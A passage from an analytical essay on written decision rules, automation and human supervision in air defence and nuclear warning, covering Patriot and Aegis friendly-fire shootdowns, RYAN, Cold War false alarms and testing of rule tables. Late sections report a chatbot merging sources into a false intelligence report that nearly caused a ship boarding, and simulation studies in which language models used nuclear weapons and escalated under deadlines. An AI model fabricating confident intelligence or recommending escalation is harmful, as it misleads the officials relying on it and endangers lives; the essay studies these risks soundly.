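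Every number in the statement involves a judgement about risk. Lowering the minimum speed would cover slower missiles but also more aircraft and helicopters. Extending the period to 06:00 would protect the ship for another hour but might lead it to shoot down a returning pilot. Like the 20% threshold at the bridge, these numbers can become wrong while the statement is still active.

### How Patriot classifies a track

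Patriot's computer compares each track's speed, height and path with stored criteria. For example, a very fast object on a steep descent fits the criteria for a ballistic missile. The battery can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends a radio signal to an aircraft and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it is hostile, because transponders fail and crews load the wrong codes.

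In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, reports in *Patriot Wars* that a contractor's engineer told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was meant for a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated a great deal of risk, and there was little at that height for it to misclassify. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where misclassification is much more likely.

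The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. From 1988 it upgraded the system to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because the engagements were too fast for people to manage step by step. Stories circulated of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war with far too much confidence in automatic mode. His main criticism of the design is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement already under way.

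### The British Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery tracked it descending towards the battery. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so directly threatens a Patriot crew. The battery sent an identification signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed both men in the aircraft, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

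The crew had followed their orders. As Hawley notes, the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence at anything the system classified as an anti-radiation missile. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, traced the accident to several earlier failures:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than the ones Iraq might have had, so they were broad enough to include a descending jet.
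- The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the backup identification modes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare their picture with anyone else's.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

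Someone could have narrowed the criteria before the war. Intelligence officers had months to consider which anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to use, while the crew had only a minute and could not do so. Narrower criteria might have missed a missile that Iraq had bought secretly. A senior officer should have weighed that risk, but the broad criteria meant that nobody did so for this war.

### The US Navy F/A-18

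After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a person to check before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone decided to take the launchers off standby.

The new arrangement failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. At the battalion's command post, the tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted the launchers prepared. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker and detected a US Navy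 F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The standby rule added a human check, but the order that ended the check was in effect an order to fire. Separate commands for readiness and permission to fire could have prevented this. The error came from how two sensible rules worked together, so anyone reading either rule alone might have missed it.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the finding hindsight bias, because the crew had done what their training and commanders encouraged. He doubts they knew they had hit an aircraft. His view is more convincing, since the false track was the crew's main information and the board knew the outcome.

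In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, designed for heavy missile attacks, had been a poor match for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have done so about four times, nearly half the number of real missiles. The soldiers at the Afghan checkpoints had the same problem with harmless cars.

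### Why supervising is a different job

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to make a crew vigilant at the right moment in a job that is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley began his answer by distinguishing between operating a system and supervising one. An operator who handles every track knows what is in the sky because the work requires it, while a supervisor watches a machine do the work and has to notice the rare case it gets wrong.

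Supervising an automated air-defence system is harder than it looks, because people watch poorly when nothing unusual happens for hours, and a system that is nearly always right gives them little reason to keep checking. When something does go wrong, the supervisor first has to work out what is happening, which takes some of the few seconds available. The supervisor also needs to know the system more deeply than an operator does, including how the software classifies targets and what would make it fail. Automation therefore tends to increase the training a crew needs, although armies often expect to need less. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army gave Patriot crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them.

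The crews had trained largely on set drills, in which success meant carrying out the steps in the right order. Hawley argues that this made them as brittle as the software. He recommends that crews practise on difficult cases, such as ambiguous tracks and wrong classifications, rather than on routine engagements, and that they learn from experience when the system is reliable and when it needs checking. He also recommends that they stay in the job long enough to become expert, which the Army's habit of moving people between posts tends to prevent.

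The Army made some of these changes, adding cases like those of 2003 to the course and teaching trainees how to query the system about a classification. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, the courses were not much longer, and tests of new Patriot software still produced similar incidents, especially when events departed from the plan. Simulators help, but their designers struggle to invent the extreme situations in which a supervisor matters most.

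Hawley's evidence is mostly experience, and nobody has run a trial comparing batteries with and without his training. The best support for his explanation is a warning about automated air defence that he drafted in 1992. A warrant officer on the team that investigated the 2003 accidents told him that it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is also pessimistic about his own remedy. He thinks it is in many cases unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

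### Iran Air Flight 655

Having people make the decision themselves would not necessarily prevent accidents like those involving the Patriot. People made the decision on the *Vincennes* when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Aegis tracked it correctly. The recorded data, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation later examined, show it climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian identification code. The men in the ship's command centre nevertheless came to believe it was an F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military code, which he had probably picked up from another aircraft at the airport. Others called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up as it approached. The captain decided to fire about three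 minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

Fogarty's team attributed the false reports largely to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation. The equipment did not help, because it showed height as a number on a small screen, so an officer had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain of the *Sides*, an American frigate nearby, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

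In the Tornado case people accepted a machine's misclassification of an aircraft, whereas here they overrode a correct picture with a wrong one. A rule might have helped. A simple program could have compared the crew's reports with the recorded track and warned in large letters that the height was increasing. Such a rule should warn the captain without blocking the shot, because an enemy pilot could send a civilian code and climb before attacking. Reading the warning would have taken the crew a second or two out of more than three minutes.

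### Later shootdowns

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely. The cruiser also fired at a second jet, but the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, which was attacking the carrier group that night.

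TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the identification system had failed without the people on watch knowing. The data link that shared aircraft positions had also been unreliable. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar. Friendly jets therefore appeared as "unknown". Navy investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong given everything available to him, and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) stresses too little training together, weak cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the decision firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the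 group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

According to the published findings, the captain decided to shoot, so the accident is not evidence against automatic fire. It shows how a check can fail when it depends on broken equipment. An operator who sees no friendly reply should first check whether the ship is receiving any replies. A rule could do this automatically by suspending the condition "no friendly reply" whenever the receiver is faulty. The Navy found that the identification fault affected other ships too, and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis's deficiencies.

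Stopping an engagement also proved difficult. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us" at about the time of the first launch. The group's battle watch captain then gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile was in the air within about a minute of the first, so an officer with the authority to veto the engagement would have needed a working channel to the ship and could have hesitated for only seconds.

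Much less is known about the worst recent case, the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, says that Kuwaiti air defences shot the fighters down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

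The term "air defences" suggests missile batteries on the ground, and some commentators soon blamed one. Three days after the event, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a Kuwaiti Patriot as the consensus explanation, but other reporting already pointed elsewhere. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which an American official said one Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles. Another official said Iranian drones had entered Kuwait's airspace shortly before.

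Investigators have confirmed none of this in public. It is unclear whether the F-15Es were sending identification codes, and Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in late September that the cause of the misidentification was still not fully explained. An October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses and gives no cause. The incident is therefore not evidence against automated air defence. If the reports about the pilot are right, a person failed to follow a written procedure. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots first check for a friendly code and, if they get none, identify the aircraft by eye.

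Aircraft also shoot down aircraft from their own side. An American F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (CBS News, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had incorrectly targeted it.

### When there is time for a veto

A veto is useful only if a person can notice a threat, check it and stop the shot before it is too late. Let *D* be the distance at which the radar first tracks an object and *K* the distance by which the defenders must hit it. If the object flies at speed *v*, the interceptor needs *F* seconds to reach it, and the computer needs *C* seconds to classify it, then the time left for people is

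*W* = (*D* − *K*) / *v* − *F* − *C*.

The table uses invented round figures, with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second and a computer that takes 10 seconds.

| Target | Speed | First tracked at | Must hit it by | Total time | Interceptor's flight | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 250 m/s | 60 km | 10 km | 200 s | 10 s | 180 s |
| Sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s | 25 km | 5 km | 67 s | 5 s | 52 s |
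| Ballistic missile | 1,500 m/s | 60 km | 15 km | 30 s | 15 s | 5 s |

Suppose an operator needs 5 seconds to notice an alert, 15 to check the identification signal and flight path, and 10 to decide and press a key. The total is 30 seconds, or 60 if the operator also has to call headquarters. With the aircraft, there is plenty of time to check the screen and make the call. With the sea-skimming missile, there is only time to check the screen. With the ballistic missile, there is no time for either, so the operator can't use a veto even if the rules grant one.

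An operator runs out of time much faster when several missiles arrive at once. If four sea-skimming missiles arrive together and one operator needs 30 seconds for each, the work takes two minutes, but the operator has only 52 seconds. Being able to abort an interceptor in flight adds a little time, at most the interceptor's flight time, and this helps only if the crew uses it to consider new information.

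The time available also affects what should happen if the crew is still undecided when it runs out. For an aircraft, it is much safer to require approval before firing, because the crew usually has time to decide and a mistaken shot kills friendly forces or civilians. For a ballistic missile heading for a city, requiring approval could easily mean that nobody fires.

To use a veto well, operators need both enough time and a source of information that does not share the machine's mistake, such as a second radar, a flight schedule or a call to another unit. The *Vincennes* crew had well over three minutes and still misread their screens. The battalion in the second Patriot accident might have spent any extra time looking at the same false track. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and the communications equipment they lacked might have made that minute useful.

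### Tighter rules or better supervisors

Armies can draw two opposite lessons from these accidents. One is to tighten the rules and add human checks, as the US did in 2003. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. On the figures above, a ballistic missile would usually have landed before permission arrived. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction did no harm that time because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets the batteries had to defend. Against an enemy with hundreds of missiles, it could have led to many deaths.

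The other lesson is to accept automatic fire and train people to supervise it well. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a mass ballistic missile attack, because operators who insist on handling each engagement would be overwhelmed. But this approach requires long training and stable crews, and the Army's record after 1991 suggests that commanders adopt the automation first and may never provide either. A commander who cannot get well-trained supervisors should assume that the automatic mode will run without effective supervision, and decide whether it is still worth using.

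Each lesson suits only some targets. Against aircraft, a person usually has time to check, and the Defense Science Board's ratio shows why checking matters when most of the traffic is friendly, so semi-automatic operation is the better default. Against ballistic missiles, the choice is mostly between automatic fire and no defence, so the commander should concentrate on setting the conditions for firing. For instance, requiring a second radar to confirm the track would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown without a human check, since interference at one site need not produce the same false missile at another. This requirement would delay firing by a few seconds and prevent some intercepts of real missiles where only one radar has a view.

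The commander also has to revise the settings as the war changes. Automatic fire may be right on a night when intelligence expects fifty missiles and friendly jets are on the ground, but wrong at dawn when the jets take off. An order permitting it should therefore state the hour the permission ends and name the officer who can end it sooner, and that officer should have the flight schedule.

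## Using rules for strategic warning and crisis decisions

A government watching for a surprise attack, especially a nuclear one, may have no real case to learn from, whereas air-defence crews can at least practise against simulated missiles and learn what a false track looks like. The government's warning staff still depend on written rules, under which they compare incoming reports with a list of warning signs, calculate what each side's forces could do and how soon, and hold an alert at a low level until other evidence confirms it.

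Calculation is the easiest of these jobs to write down. *Decision Support Systems for Command and Control* (Cardenas, 1997), a US Army War College student paper, proposed an aid for strategic commanders that would project both sides' forces over time and terrain. It would start with rates from combat simulations, and analysts would correct those rates with results from real fighting. Its main purpose would be to flag relationships between time, distance and force that a commander might miss.

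Suppose a neighbouring state can mass ten brigades on the border in five days, while the defender needs 12 days to bring up its reserves. If both start on the same day, the border is exposed for a week. The program can calculate that gap, but it cannot establish whether the neighbour intends to attack. Moving the reserves early might also convince the neighbour that the defender is planning an attack. Cardenas notes that decisions at this level are partly political and often require consulting allies.

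### An expert system for warning analysts

In the early 1980s the defence contractor ESL and Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built an expert system that helped military analysts absorb hundreds of reports and predict where and when an armed conflict might break out. The program, described in *An Expert System for Indications and Warning Analysis* (Lenat, Clarkson and Kiremidjian, 1983), had 60 if-then rules and 170 other entries describing the things the reports were about.

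The same three people also designed a battlefield version. Kiremidjian, Clarkson and Lenat, in *Expert System for Tactical Indications and Warning (I&W) Analysis*, define an indicator as a class of activities that signals an important change in the threat from an enemy force. They compare the analyst to a physician, who turns several temperature readings into "fever slowly increasing" before attempting a diagnosis. One of their sample rules activates the indicator "artillery is well forward and massed" if all of these conditions have held within the last two hours:

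- All the enemy division's own batteries are in place, along with several from other units.
- The batteries are close behind the front line, at no more than a third of their maximum range, and near several important targets.
- The evidence comes from a highly reliable imaging sensor and is less than 30 minutes old.
- Radio traffic connected with artillery has increased.
- Supplies are building up in the sector.

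The last two conditions are themselves indicators, which gives some protection against deception. An enemy who put dummy guns near the front would also have to fake the radio traffic and the supplies. A second rule predicts that massed artillery will be followed within two hours by more communications and engineering work. If neither appears, the analyst has a reason to look at the guns again.

The program that Lenat and colleagues built also gave each rule a strong and a weak set of conditions, and ran the two sets separately. For example, the strong set might require a recent photograph of the guns, while the weak set could be met by a refugee's account. If "attack likely tomorrow" appeared only in the weak run, the program could trace the difference to the few facts responsible, so the analyst would know what to check first.

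These methods cannot make up for a lack of experience. Another sample rule lists signs that an enemy is about to use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, such as dispersing units, decontamination equipment and a favourable wind. It gives a 50% probability of use within 24 hours if the enemy has not used such weapons before, and 90% if it has. Kiremidjian and colleagues acknowledge that a nuclear battlefield would be unprecedented and that the analysis would rest largely on expert judgement. The 50% is therefore a guess, but on a screen it would look the same as a figure based on many past cases.

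### RYAN and the list that confirmed itself

The Soviet Union used a computer and a list of indicators on a much larger scale. Its intelligence services had failed to anticipate the German invasion of 1941 and were determined not to be surprised again, as Live Science's *Able Archer* recounts. By the early 1980s, the Soviets were also alarmed by the Pershing II, an American missile due for deployment in Europe, according to *Operation RYAN Able Archer 83 and Miscalculation*. The missile could reach the Soviet Union in minutes and, in theory, destroy the nuclear command before it could order a reply.

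In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the Soviet KGB, told a secret meeting of senior officials that the United States was preparing for a possible nuclear first strike. According to the Nuclear Museum, Andropov announced an intelligence programme to detect it, called RYAN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The programme relied mainly on officers stationed abroad.

The programme also had a computer model meant to measure the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the model to 1979. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a declassified review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which found that the model held more than 40,000 weighted elements and that the Soviets were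 "highly dependent" on it during the war scare. According to the board, the model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its operators regarded 60% as the minimum for safety, and by 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45%.

Even if all 40,000 weights had been right, the score would have measured Soviet strength relative to the United States, not whether anyone in Washington wanted a war. It was falling largely because the Soviet economy was stagnating. The designers had assumed that the United States would attack if it became strong enough, so the program counted Soviet economic trouble as a sign of attack.

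The list of indicators had a different flaw. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a KGB catalogue from 1984–85 with 292 signs that might precede a surprise missile attack. Many concerned activity in and around offices in Washington, including the White House parking lot. Suppose that each sign turns up by chance in 5% of peaceful months. Officers would then find about

292 × 0.05 ≈ 15

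signs in an ordinary month, and a month with none would almost never happen. Fifteen signs of a nuclear attack look alarming to anyone who does not know that fifteen is normal.

The way officers collected the signs made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow then treated the reports as evidence for the fear that had led it to draw up the list of signs. Headquarters also told the London office to watch the price paid to blood donors, apparently unaware that British donors were unpaid.

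Some Western observers dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda, but a study published by the CIA (1997) concluded that genuine fear was the more accurate explanation. Historians still disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. Some regard the Soviet reaction to Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, as the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis. Others, as the Wilson Center notes, see it much less dramatically.

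Two changes would improve the list without requiring a better computer. It would record how often each sign appears in months when nothing happens, and it would include signs that count against an attack, such as senior officials going on holiday. Officers would have to report those signs as carefully as the others.

### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Indicators give warning over days or months, but satellites and radars have to give it in minutes because a missile launched from the American Midwest or central Russia takes about half an hour to reach the other country.

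On 9 November 1979, a test scenario entered live warning computers, and screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet strike on its way. The procedure required senior officers to confer at once. While they did so, missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. The officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

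In the false alarm of 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no military sense, the Pentagon's screens did not match, and NORAD's own sensors again showed nothing. The cause was a failed chip worth less than a dollar. To test the lines, a communications device continually sent messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The same thing happened three days later. The messages had no proper check that the data had arrived unchanged, although such a check is one of the simplest rules an engineer can write.

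In the Soviet case, the error began in the sensors. On 26 September 1983, the early-warning satellites reported one American Minuteman missile and then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer who had to pass the assessment up the chain of command, reported the warning as a false alarm.

Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he did not trust the satellite system, which he knew was new. Ground radar operators could not see any missiles. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the designers had not anticipated.

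Petrov later put the odds at about even, so his decision was partly a gamble. Only more senior people could have ordered a launch, but a warning from him would have reached leaders who already feared a surprise attack. In all these cases, people needed evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. The American officers had procedures for getting it, while Petrov relied more on his knowledge of how the system worked.

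### What a second sensor is worth

The obvious safeguard is a rule that an alert may not rise until two sensors agree. Suppose that each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so in the same period is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault that affects both at once, such as a bad computer between the sensors and the screens. If *p* is the false-alarm rate of each sensor and *s* is the shared fraction, the chance of a joint false alarm is

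*s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 1/10,000.

The shared fault makes joint false alarms a hundred times more common, even though each sensor is as good as before. Even if only 1% of the false alarms were shared, their joint rate would still be about eleven times higher than with independent sensors.

The table converts these figures to ten-minute periods, of which there are 52,560 in a year. The last column uses the illustrative assumptions that a real attack happens once in 200 years and that each sensor would detect it 95% of the time.

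| Arrangement | False alarms | How often | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 period in 1,000 | About once a week | 1 in 11,000 |
| Two independent sensors | 1 period in 1,000,000 | Once in 19 years | 8% |
| Two sensors with a tenth of false alarms shared | 1 period in 10,000 | Five times a year | 1 in 1,200 |

Even with two independent sensors, an alarm is far more likely to be false than real, because attacks are so rare. But the probability that it is real depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders believe a crisis has made an attack a hundred times more likely, that probability rises from 8% to 90%. A programme like RYAN is therefore dangerous even if it never triggers an alert, because it can make leaders much more willing to believe the next false alarm.

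American practice requires confirmation from sensors that work on different physical principles, usually satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile in flight. Sunlight on clouds might set off a heat sensor but not a radar. A second sensor helps much less if both signals go through one computer. In the 1979 alarm, several command posts saw the attack on their screens, but they were all seeing the same data. A good two-sensor rule would therefore require the two reports to arrive by separate routes, for example with a telephone call to the radar site.

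If each sensor misses 5% of real attacks and their misses are independent, requiring both to agree raises the share of missed attacks to nearly 10%. Confirmation also takes several minutes, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. A missile from a submarine near the coast might leave no time for confirmation. Governments can accept these drawbacks more easily if some of their weapons would survive a first strike, because they can then wait before responding.

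### Whether simple rules scale up

In a 2009 textbook on decision support, Simon French, John Maule and Nadia Papamichail doubted that simple heuristics could scale up to complex problems, where the aims are unclear and several parties have a say. A nuclear crisis is such a problem, because a president may want to protect cities, reassure allies and avoid a wider war, and the allies may disagree about which of these aims matters most.

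Keller and Katsikopoulos, whose checkpoint rule used three questions, concede much of this. They say their heuristics do not apply to "wicked" problems, which have unclear objectives or several disagreeing stakeholders. Heuristics suit an individual decision maker with a clear aim and an answer that can be checked against the facts. For wicked problems, they point to "soft" methods, which help people clarify their objectives and work together. They say the two approaches are similar in that both are designed for cases where good data on probabilities or preferences may be missing.

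They also give an example that limits the objection by showing that high stakes do not by themselves rule out a simple rule. Economists at the Bank of England developed a fast-and-frugal tree to forecast whether a bank is at risk of failing. None of 20 versions of logistic regression using the same economic indicators did better. A bank failure can threaten a whole economy, but whether a particular bank will fail is a narrow question whose answer eventually becomes known.

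The same distinction applies during a crisis. Whether missiles have been launched has a definite answer, and a rule about sensors can help to find it. Whether the other side is planning an attack is harder to establish, because officials can always explain a quiet month as a postponed attack. How to respond has no correct answer to check a rule against. The critics are right that rules can't settle this last question, but a written procedure can still require officials to consult allies and call the other side before the government decides.

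### A false report about a Chinese ship

By 2026 language models had become another source of false warning. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that during that spring's war with Iran an intelligence report had circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Four sources told them that the military made plans to intercept the ship, according to a summary by the news agency Report (2026). Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air.

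Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with a chatbot. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which relays more of CNN's account, reports that the analyst had asked the chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

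The account comes from anonymous sources, and CNN could not determine what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. A defence official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to rigorous verification. CNN's sources described a decentralised push to use AI, with no single set of standards for checking the tools' output.

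The error resembles a fault shared by two sensors. A single program had interpreted both the public and the secret intelligence, but a reader who saw them agree could easily take them for two separate confirmations. The second use of AI also made the error harder to notice, because a polished report in the usual format looks as if it has gone through the usual checks.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating for *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident without seeing the sources.

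A written rule could have stopped this report earlier, for example by requiring a second analyst to read the original manifest and confirm the identification, without using the first analyst's summary, before any report leads to a boarding. The strong and weak conditions from 1983 would also have suited the problem. Under them, analysts would check the chatbot's identification of the cargo if the conclusion did not hold without it. A rule-based program might have misidentified the cargo too, for instance by matching an ambiguous description to the wrong entry in a list of controlled goods, but an official could have seen which entry it had matched.

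### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested language models as decision makers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. No model surrendered, and all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

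The deadline result is the most relevant to warning because real crises have deadlines. An adviser that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might recommend something very different when missiles are fifteen minutes away. A written rule gives the same answer with or without a deadline, unless time is one of its conditions.

An earlier study suggests that the choice of model affects the recommendations. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others, and the recommendations also varied with the country in the scenario. Replacing one model with another could therefore change the advice a government gets in a crisis, even if nobody had decided to change policy.

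Neither study shows how a real government would behave with such an adviser. In Payne's games, models played against each other with no lives at stake, and both studies used models that are now old. The results are good reasons to test any crisis adviser under time pressure and to retest it after each update, but they are weak evidence of how often a current model would recommend nuclear use.

### Commitments to human control

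Governments have so far concentrated on the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use these weapons. In a 2024 joint statement, as Keating recounts, the United States and China agreed that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That year the US Congress made it national policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use them.

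These are political commitments or statements of policy, and none gives other countries a way to check compliance. An inspector could not easily tell whether an officer is weighing the evidence or approving whatever the screen shows.

The American and Chinese statement also does not address what happens before the decision. Keating argues that the ship incident shows the limits of keeping a human in the loop, since people were in charge throughout and still nearly boarded the vessel because of a false report. The three Western powers' pledge is better here because the word "informing" covers warning and intelligence as well as the launch. To put the pledge into practice, a government would have to specify which reports may raise a nuclear alert, which original evidence a person must see first, and who may cancel the alert if that evidence is missing.

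## Testing the rules and combining them with learned models

Whether a written rule governs a nuclear alert or a request for artillery fire, somebody should look for its faults before anyone depends on it. A reasonable test has six steps:

1. Check the rules for gaps and contradictions.
2. Replay past cases that the authors of the rules did not use.
3. Try rare cases, and ask somebody to play an enemy who knows the rules.
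4. Run the aid with the crew who will use it and the data feeds they will really have.
5. Set limits on where, when and for what the crew may use it.
6. Monitor its performance and revise it.

An officer can do the first step for a short rule with a pencil.

### Listing every combination

Suppose an artillery headquarters writes new rules for handling fire requests, based on whether a protected building is within 500 metres of the target, whether the troops asking for fire are under attack, and whether a battery is in range.

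- **Rule A:** If a protected building is near, hold the request for the commander.
- **Rule B:** If the troops are under attack and a battery is in range, fire at once.
- **Rule C:** If no protected building is near, the troops are not under attack and a battery is in range, put the request in the queue.
- **Rule D:** If no protected building is near, the troops are not under attack and no battery is in range, pass the request to the air staff.

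Each rule looks sensible by itself. Three yes-or-no conditions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| Protected building near | Troops under attack | Battery in range | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A and B | Contradiction |
| Yes | Yes | No | A | Hold for the commander |
| Yes | No | Yes | A | Hold for the commander |
| Yes | No | No | A | Hold for the commander |
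| No | Yes | Yes | B | Fire at once |
| No | Yes | No | None | Gap |
| No | No | Yes | C | Queue |
| No | No | No | D | Pass to the air staff |

When troops under attack are out of range of every battery and no protected building is near the target, no rule applies, so one of the most urgent requests the headquarters could receive gets no response. Sending it to the air staff with priority fills the gap. The contradiction is harder to resolve. If the target is near a school, the troops are under attack and a battery is in range, rule A holds the request and rule B orders the guns to fire. Some programs would apply whichever rule comes first in the file, so the outcome would depend on the order in which someone typed them. The commander has to choose which risk to accept, and the table only shows that nobody has yet done so. It also can't reveal a condition that nobody thought of, such as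 refugees in an unlisted building.

Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in the table. Ten conditions produce 1,024 rows, and 20 produce 1,048,576. At one minute per row, an officer working eight hours a day for 250 days a year would need almost nine years to check the larger table.

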